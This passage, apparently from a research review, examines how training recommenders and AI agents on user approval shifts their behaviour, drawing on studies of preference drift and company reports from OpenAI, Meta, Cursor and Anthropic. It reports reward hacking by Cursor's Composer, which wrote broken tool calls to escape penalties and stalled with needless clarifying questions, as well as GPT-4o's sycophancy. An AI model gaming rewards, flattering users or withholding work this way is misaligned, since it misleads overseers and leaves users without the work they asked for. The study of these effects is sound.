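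Some of these outer loops now run largely without engineers. *AgentX* (2026) describes a set of AI agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that propose changes to the company's recommenders, write the code and test it on live users. In three weeks, the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch and raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%. Safety metrics can block a change, and people review it before it launches. But time in the app would rise whether a change served users' existing tastes better or shifted their tastes towards watching more.

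### Four kinds of preference drift

The term "preference drift" covers four different changes, and a developer should respond to them differently.

Users' preferences can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A programmer who moves from a hobby project to a bank's payment system will want the agent to ask more questions. The developer should let the agent adapt to this change.

The system can change users' tastes. In the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, exposure to a topic increases interest in it. An agent would also change its users' tastes if they came to resent questions because it had stopped asking any.

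Users can want the same things as before but judge the results by a different standard. Someone who has read hundreds of polished answers may mark down one that would have impressed them a year earlier. This is one reason a reward model can go out of date between rounds of data collection. Standards can also fall, as when a user gets so used to small unrequested changes that they stop objecting.

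An agent's average approval rate can change because its mix of users changes, even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, of whom half approve of 80% of its questions and half approve of 40%, for an average of 60%. If 300 people leave the first group, perhaps because the agent has become reckless, the average falls to 51%. A developer might conclude that users are tired of questions and train the agent to ask even less, which could drive away more of the users who wanted them.

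A log of approvals could show the same decline in all four cases. The developer can rule out a change in the mix of users by following the same people over time, and can find out what the system caused by leaving a random group of users on an older version. Asking people to grade old outputs again shows whether their judgement has changed, but not whether their tastes or their standards moved.

### Estimating and penalizing induced shifts

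Waiting to measure a harmful preference shift means letting it happen to real people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such shifts before release. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They represented preferences and items as directions, and a user valued an item most when it pointed the same way as their preferences.

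The researchers scored everything a user chose by three sets of preferences: those the user had at that moment, those the user started with, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. They did not try to define a good change in preferences. The penalized recommenders trained on all three scores with equal weight, so a system that changed its users' preferences a lot gained on the first score but lost on the other two.

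The table gives the average results for simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes the long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes the next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
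| Optimizes the long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalized long-run recommender were the most engaged, but the items they chose had no value when judged by their initial preferences. Even the recommender that looked only one step ahead noticeably shifted its users' preferences. The penalty kept users of the long-run recommender much closer to their initial and natural preferences, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would accept it willingly.

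A real developer could not see users' true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. That model correctly ranked the penalized long-run recommender above the unpenalized one. But it understated the harm from the unpenalized recommender, estimating the total of its three scores at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

These results come from simulated users whom the researchers designed to be worth manipulating. Users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so the recommender could perform better by pushing others towards those preferences. It may gain less from manipulating real users. The comparison with natural preferences is also harder to apply to agents, because random videos are mostly harmless but a coding agent that took random actions would be dangerous. The nearest equivalent is probably a copy of the agent that receives no updates.

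### Which preferences should count?

A developer who adds the three scores avoids choosing between them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined that choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found no satisfactory general answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. To model drifting preferences, the reward function R_θ can instead depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. An instruction to "optimise the user's preferences" is then incomplete, because it does not specify whether to use θ from the start, the end or each moment in between. Different choices can favour opposite behaviour.

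In the researchers' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he becomes a believer if the system shows him one. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Three showings total +100, so a system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If the system uses only his final preferences, one showing is enough, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. The researchers consider ordinary RLHF similar to this second case, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

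A system that uses only a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change that person. If Bob starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will steer him back if he changes his mind. The other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores every step at −10 once he is a poet.

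Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob if it scores him by his preferences at each moment. But it has an incentive to show clickbait, which attracts attention now and makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that planned further ahead would account for the lost trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. The formal structure doesn't determine which influence is legitimate, because the numbers in Bob's case could also describe a welcome change, such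 as a tutor getting a pupil who dislikes mathematics interested in it.

The same uncertainty could arise with an agent. Suppose that in January a user wanted the agent to ask before every deletion, but by June the user finds these questions tiresome. If the agent has proved reliable and the user has checked its work, the agent should follow the June preference. If the user has just stopped thinking about the harm a bad deletion could do, the January preference is the better guide. Training on June's approval signals would teach the agent the June preference in both cases.

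### What field studies found

Simulations can show that a recommender could change people, but not how much real recommenders change them. Field studies have found large effects on what people see and much smaller effects on what they think.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing posts on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24) than the latest tweets did.

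For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the engagement ranking's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political content, then, the behaviour that the company counted as approval conflicted with people's considered answers.

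Milli and colleagues simulated training on explicit ratings by re-ranking about twenty tweets per person according to that person's own answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so explicit ratings preserved some of the readers' prejudices.

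In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users and examined which values the ranking amplified. They attribute the feed's misalignment to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove the misalignment.

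Both studies concern the gap between behaviour and stated wishes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested a separate question, whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, while the recommendations were evenly split for others. The fourth experiment assigned people to a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at a constant level.

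The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but the researchers found no substantial effect on political attitudes. The first video did affect moderates' opinions, so the experiment could detect a change. Liu and colleagues point out that sessions of 15 to 30 minutes cannot rule out effects from years of exposure, or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

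An earlier experiment on Facebook, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. Total engagement with those sources fell, but people reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. The time they spent on Facebook did not change significantly. Totals and rates can also diverge for agents. An agent that asks only its most important questions may get fewer refusals in total but have a larger share of its questions refused. A developer who tracks only one of these measures could misjudge whether users are objecting more or less.

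These findings are evidence against the idea that any system trained on reactions quickly reshapes its users. They are weaker evidence about whether people's attitude to an agent's questions would change. Willingness to read a permission request is closer to a habit, and may change more easily than opinions about gun control, which are often longstanding and part of how people see themselves. Selection can also favour an agent that doesn't ask even if users never change, as it did in the ask-or-act model, where c was fixed.

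### A recommender trained directly on its users

Large recommenders now use reinforcement learning to learn from user reactions, much as Cursor's coding agent does. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such recommender from Kuaishou's OneRec Team. The company tested it on apps with 400 million daily users.

The reward comes mainly from viewing time. Because people spend longer on longer videos, the system compares each viewing with the same person's history for videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and watched 80% of similar videos for 40 seconds or less, the viewing gets a score of 0.8. The top quarter of viewings in each training batch count as +1, and any video the user explicitly disliked counts as −1. The system discards everything else. It therefore doesn't treat a lukewarm reaction as approval, unlike an agent developer who counts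 silence as success. But because the threshold is relative, a quarter of each batch can count as positive even if people are enjoying the app less than they used to.

The team also tested training the system on reactions to its own recommendations. When it trained only on reactions to the older recommender's choices, time in the main app rose by 0.165% compared with the previous version of OneRec, but comments fell by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9%. When the training data also included reactions to OneRec's own choices, time in the app rose by 0.227%, comments by 6.4% and views by 0.7%. These results are direct evidence that online learning from user reactions can work at scale, and that a system learns more from reactions to its own behaviour than from another system's logs.

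The OneRec Team argues that rewards based on real user feedback avoid reward hacking, because the system has no flawed reward model to exploit. Removing that source of error still leaves the gap between what people watch and what they would choose on reflection, which Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. The choice of signal also matters. In the team's comparison, training on viewing time and training on a reward model increased time in the main app by similar amounts, 0.299% and 0.269%, but comments rose by only 0.9% with the viewing-time reward, compared with 15.5% with the reward model.

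### What carries over to agents

Selection on user reactions works the same way for agents and recommenders, and in both cases users don't see the alternatives. Someone who watches a mediocre video doesn't know what else the system could have shown, just as an agent's user doesn't see how the session would have gone if the agent had asked before acting.

Recommender systems usually learn about alternatives the user hasn't seen by showing some items at random. A random video wastes a minute at worst, but an agent that deleted random files would do real damage. Agents can safely randomize only by asking more often, so an agent could ask about a random sample of the actions it would otherwise take without asking. This would take some of the user's time, but it would give the developer refusals that the log would otherwise lack.

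A recommender's mistakes mostly affect the person watching, who can scroll past a bad suggestion. An agent can delete the only copy of a file or message someone outside the conversation, and the people it harms may never give the developer feedback. But damage from an agent, such as the missing database key, often leaves evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes.

Users of agents can also state limits, such as "never delete anything outside the temporary folder". Recommenders offer cruder controls, such as a "do not recommend" button, and platforms rarely receive such signals. A developer can check an agent's actions against a stated limit regardless of how satisfied the user seems, so scope is a more stable standard than approval.

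A stated limit can still conflict with a later wish. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to honour, but Alice has at least stated both. If an agent instead learns from her approval that she no longer minds, it may drop the limit even though she never lifted it.

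## What companies found when they trained on live user feedback

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each trained products on their users' reactions and published accounts of what changed. These accounts are mainly relevant to the second link of the hypothesis, that updates act on differences in approval. The products' behaviour changed, but not always in the same direction. A Meta chatbot began asking fewer questions, and Cursor's coding agent began asking too many.

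### A new reward in ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May explained that OpenAI trains the model on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

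OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. The A/B test was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had been trained to earn good ones.

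OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

This suggests that approval signals can push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want, but the evidence isn't conclusive because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no comparison with a version that lacked the new reward. Sycophancy also differs from overreach. ChatGPT was mostly giving answers, and anyone who read them could see the flattery. If an agent deletes the wrong file and reports that it tidied the folder, users might take longer to notice and complain.

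### Hearts, goodbyes and fewer questions

The Meta experiment by Han and colleagues isolates the effect of the signal much better. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to a predicted heart emoji. That weight was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

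The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like a chatbot from the start would probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a million prompts would yield roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. With so few hearts, the moderate version's gain is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation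 treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. The reward model learned this association, which led the chatbot to end conversations. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues found this most often when the prompt was unclear and the chatbot should have asked what the user meant.

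Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a less noticeable change that matters more for the hypothesis. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline answer ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the answer with the higher heart score ends by offering a list of resources.

This is the most direct evidence from a live product that training on approval can reduce how often a system asks questions, because the three versions were otherwise identical. But many of the lost questions were generic offers such as "How can I help you further?", which few people would miss. None was a request for permission, because the chatbot was not taking actions such as deleting data. The result supports the second link for questions in general, but it doesn't show whether check-ins before risky actions would disappear as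 easily.

The researchers dealt with the goodbyes by comparing several weights and preferring the moderate one. It reduced the helpfulness score by about 4%, compared with 16% for the aggressive version, and they saw no obvious reward hacking. But the moderate version asked only about half as many follow-up questions as before. A developer who lowers the weight until the strange behaviour disappears may therefore still have a system that asks far fewer follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

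### Why users skip the thumbs-up on a question

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta product, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 to increase engagement. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measured total use among those who used them at all. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

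The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of answers. The team also trained smaller models to predict how real users would react, including whether they would press thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

The thumbs-up model favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues observed that users often skipped the thumbs-up on early clarifying replies and reacted to the concrete answer at the end. Suppose a user asks a character for a birthday poem, and the character first asks whose birthday it is. The user says it is their sister's, then gives the finished poem a thumbs-up. The question made the poem better, but the data records it only as a message without a thumbs-up.

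This finding suggests that the first link could hold even if users don't mind being asked. They may be happy with the question but show their approval only after they get what they wanted. An agent would face the same problem if a developer attached each approval signal only to its last action.

The thumbs-up data had other faults. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the signal rewarded those too. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. Reward models also gave too much weight to how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

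Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, so they used these models to help select training data through rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate answers, reward models rank them, and the next version learns to imitate the best one if it scores above a threshold. The main score comes from annotators' preferences, and the predicted thumbs-up and continuation only adjust the ranking. This gives training fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the signal, because the candidates are only a few answers that an existing model would plausibly write.

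It doesn't remove the bias. If the candidates include a clarifying question and a long answer, the predicted thumbs-up still counts in favour of the long answer. How much this affected the released characters is unknown, because the team tracked twelve features of their responses across all 15 versions, including false refusals, emojis and preachy tone, but not how often they asked questions. So the study shows that the signal was biased against questions, whereas Han and colleagues measured a drop in questions after training.

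### Version 12 and reward models that go out of date

The reward from annotators could mislead too. On conversations from live traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful releases, which made version 12 look like the best release so far. But when real users tried it, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

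As an early warning, the reward model had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. Nie and colleagues believe that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of answers on which the reward model had little data, making its high scores for them unreliable. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble, and aims for a win rate of about 60% and never more than 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and the gains in engagement returned. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it comes from a single failure and works only because the team could check the reward model's scores against a separate measure, engagement. A developer worried about overreach would need a separate count of unauthorised actions.

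Reward models also went out of date quickly. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that annotators preferred, in batches of live chats collected on four dates in 2024. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Last data in the reward model | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
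| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model did no better than chance on chats collected less than a month later. It did somewhat better on a simpler task, in which annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation, but its accuracy also fell there, from 72.5% to 57.2%.

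This probably happened because each new version of the chatbot produced new kinds of conversation that the older reward models had never seen. Preference drift is a less likely explanation. If people's tastes had reversed between September and December, a model trained on all the data should have struggled with the September batch, but the bottom row shows that it did slightly better on that batch than the September model. The annotators' guidelines also stayed nearly the same throughout. A developer who froze the reward model to keep it from following changing tastes would therefore soon be training on something close to noise.

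Retraining on recent data helps. In an A/B test, a version trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on prompts from earlier models' conversations. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train on new conversations sooner, regardless of how this affects their systems' habits.

Training on recent conversations can also pass habits from one version of a chatbot to the next. Nie and colleagues suspected that conversation history can lead a chatbot to use too many emojis, a problem developers often blame on the reward model. To test this, they removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in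 the conversations used as prompts, and they began to clean those conversations before training.

The same could happen with questions. If an agent is trained on logs from an earlier version that rarely checked in, it may learn to check in rarely too, even if the developer has corrected the reward. Nobody has reported testing this.

### How Cursor taught Tab to stay quiet

Cursor has trained two products on live feedback. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion in the editor. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by continuing to type. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the company wanted Tab to learn when to show nothing.

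Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a system that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when it puts the chance of acceptance above 25%. If an accepted suggestion adds a to the reward and a rejected one subtracts b, the threshold is b / (a + b). Swapping the two numbers, so that acceptance adds 0.25 and rejection subtracts 0.75, would raise the threshold to 75%. The developer sets the system's level of caution by choosing a and b, much as the ratio of penalties determines whether the agent asks in the ask-or-act model. Cursor's real reward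 is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

Cursor trained its Tab model with policy gradient rather than leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate filter. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used such a filter in 2022, a small statistical model that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Policy gradient requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing each version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

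The new model, announced in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share that programmers accepted was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions that programmers would have rejected. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

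Tab learned from user acceptance and rejection at scale and became more restrained. This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, that learning from user approval always makes a system do more.

Conditions were unusually favourable, though. Tab can't change any code until the programmer presses a key, so every action needs the programmer's approval. The programmer sees the whole suggestion, which is usually short enough to judge at a glance. Ignoring it takes no effort and still counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Inaction counts as approval instead when an agent has already edited a file and its developer checks later whether the edit is still there.

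### A coding agent that asked too much

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and Cursor also measures how often those edits stay in the user's code. In A/B tests that Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026, live training increased how often edits stayed by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%.

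These metrics all improved modestly. Fewer complaints and faster responses suggest that the agent got better in ways users noticed. The persistence figure is weaker evidence, since an edit can also survive because nobody looked at it. Cursor published no sample sizes or confidence intervals with the results.

The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes it writes a call that doesn't work. The engineers originally discarded these sessions. Composer then learned to write broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded session could not earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

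In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, no matter how rarely the agent edited. Through monitoring, the engineers noticed that the share of responses containing edits had begun to fall steeply, and they changed the reward until it stabilised.

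Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulations but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object to a system that cheats. They point out that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument has some merit, since a user whose agent keeps asking questions instead of writing code will soon get annoyed.

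Neither example supports the argument very well, though. Both kinds of hacking arose because the reward left something out, and users' annoyance could not correct the behaviour because it did not reach the reward in the right form. In the case of the questions, people found the problem by watching a graph of edits. The argument also covers only what users notice.

### Do people approve of handing over judgement?

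The cases so far show what happens once a company trains on a signal. Whether users prefer a system that takes decisions for them is a separate question, which belongs to the first link. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined it in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could lead a person to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The last kind is closest to the behaviour of an agent. In a typical example, a user asks Claude what to say to a partner, receives a complete message and sends it unchanged. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

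Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. About one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In conversations about software development, they were below 1%, even counting moderate cases.

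To find out how people felt about these exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Users had asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and were pleased with them.

The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and expressed regret, or had come to see a value judgement as not their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they had not discovered that the beliefs were false. This closely matches the ask-or-act model, in which handing over a decision earns approval, and approval falls only if the person later finds out that the decision was bad. Sharma and colleagues could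 detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so the data probably include many regretted actions with good ratings.

The researchers tested whether a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, favours disempowering answers. This is related to whether training on such ratings would make Claude take more decisions for people. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. The preference model then chose the best of a growing number of these answers. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share among its choices should have risen as it had more to choose from, but the share stayed about the same.

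The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it measured more than whether users gave a thumbs-up. It seems to have removed the bias in users' raw ratings without introducing the opposite bias. Some of the more empowering answers asked for the user's consent or referred the user back to their own values. The preference model scored these about the same as direct verdicts, so training on it would neither remove nor encourage such check-ins. However, the grader that classified the answers was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

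These results may not apply directly to agents. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Topics and users differ between the two groups, although the researchers found the same pattern across all topics. Anthropic cautions that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The analysis also excluded purely technical conversations, such as coding help. Someone who is pleased with a ready-made message to a partner may feel differently about an agent that changes a database without asking. Experiments with simulated users have tested more directly whether training on ratings leads to manipulation.

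The study also found that the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for instance, people send fewer complaints about those mistakes, so other kinds of feedback make up a larger share of the total. A developer who saw a rise in overreach among rated sessions would also have difficulty telling whether the model or the mix of feedback had changed.

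### Why the direction varied

The companies trained on similar signals and got opposite results. The most likely explanation is that their rewards differed in how they scored asking a question or doing nothing, compared with acting.

| System | Score for acting or answering | Score for asking or doing nothing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot, trained on hearts | 1 with a heart, 0 without | Usually 0, the lowest possible score | About half as many follow-up questions |
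| Meta's characters, thumbs-up model | 1 with a thumbs-up, 0 without | Usually 0, because the thumbs-up comes later | The model preferred long answers to clarifying questions |
| Cursor Tab (simplified) | 0.75 if accepted, −0.25 if rejected | 0, which is better than a rejection | 21% fewer suggestions |
| Cursor Composer, before the fix | Depended partly on the edits it made | No penalty for code it didn't write | More questions and far fewer edits |

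Zero is the worst score in the top two rows, but in the bottom two it avoids a penalty. An invented example shows how the scoring rule can change what training favours even when users behave the same way. Suppose that users praise 10% of an agent's edits, complain about 20% and ignore 70%, and that they never react to its questions. If the developer counts only praise, an edit earns 0.1 on average and a question earns 0, so training favours editing. If the developer also subtracts 1 for each complaint, an edit earns −0.1, so training favours asking. If the developer then counts every ignored edit as a success, an edit earns 0.6, so training favours editing more strongly than it did under the first rule.

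Composer offers the best support for this explanation. Its engineers changed the reward within one product and the decline in edits stopped, whereas the other comparisons are between products with different users and tasks. GPT-4o offers weaker support because OpenAI has not published its reward values or any figures on how often the model asked questions.

Training depends on which user reactions the developer records and how the developer scores them, so knowing whether users like questions isn't enough to settle the first link of the hypothesis. A developer who penalises rejected actions and scores questions as neutral may well get an overly timid agent, while one who counts only praise, or treats silence as praise, should expect fewer questions.

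Restoring a normal overall rate of edits is not enough either, because an agent could do that while asking about all the wrong things. Tab's reward works because it distinguishes between cases, so Tab stays quiet only when acceptance is unlikely. Cursor's fix for Composer stabilised the overall rate of edits, but the company has not said whether the agent now asks about risky edits and makes safe ones without asking.

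### What the companies have not published

All of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and outsiders cannot check it. The companies have good reasons not to release the logs, which contain private conversations and code, but as a result nobody else has repeated any of the live tests. Some figures are also deliberately incomplete. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts across ten models but redact the numbers behind it. Nie and colleagues plot the growth of engagement relative to a starting value of 1, without giving the underlying level.

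Companies also choose which problems to describe and in how much detail. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o as "relatively thin", but praised the longer one that followed within days (Willison, 2025). The longer post contained nearly everything now known about the cause. Without it, the public would know about the short-term feedback but not about the added reward, the favourable A/B test or the testers' doubts. Other companies may have had similar episodes and published nothing.

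Companies are probably more likely to notice and report an agent that asks too many questions than one that acts without permission. When Composer asked too much, the rate of edits fell, and Cursor sells edits, so someone was bound to notice. If an agent instead drifted towards acting without permission, the rate of edits would rise, and so might the number that persisted, as long as users overlooked the unwanted ones. The usual graphs would then show an improvement. Cursor has reported an agent that asked too much, and no company has reported one that learned to overreach from approval, but this difference reveals little about which happens more often.

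The A/B tests were also short. Meta measured its characters over seven days, which is too little time for people to get used to an agent and stop checking its work. None of the companies measured review, so their accounts provide no evidence about the third and fourth links.

No company has published a measure of overreach across successive versions of a product that learns from its users. Cursor may be able to produce one. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists internal tests of how the agent handles ambiguous requests, how it responds to interruptions, and whether it starts editing code when the user has only asked a question. The report gives detailed scores for coding ability but not for these tests.

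## Training experiments with simulated users

Cursor and Meta trained different products on different users, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the reward. If language models play the users, researchers can repeat the same training and change only one thing, such as the reward or the user's patience. A simulated user has a goal, answers the agent's questions and, in some experiments, rates the result. Researchers can also study harmful behaviour this way without exposing real people to it.

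Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every User Says It All* that telling a model to play a vaguer user may also change what that user knows and wants. To avoid this, they left the simulated user unchanged and blanked out random sentences in its replies before the agent read them.

These experiments mainly test the second link of the hypothesis, that training updates depend on differences in reward. Some used users' approval as the reward, but most of those on asking questions rewarded correct results or well-chosen questions instead.

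### A booking agent that hid its errors

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model in four settings, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

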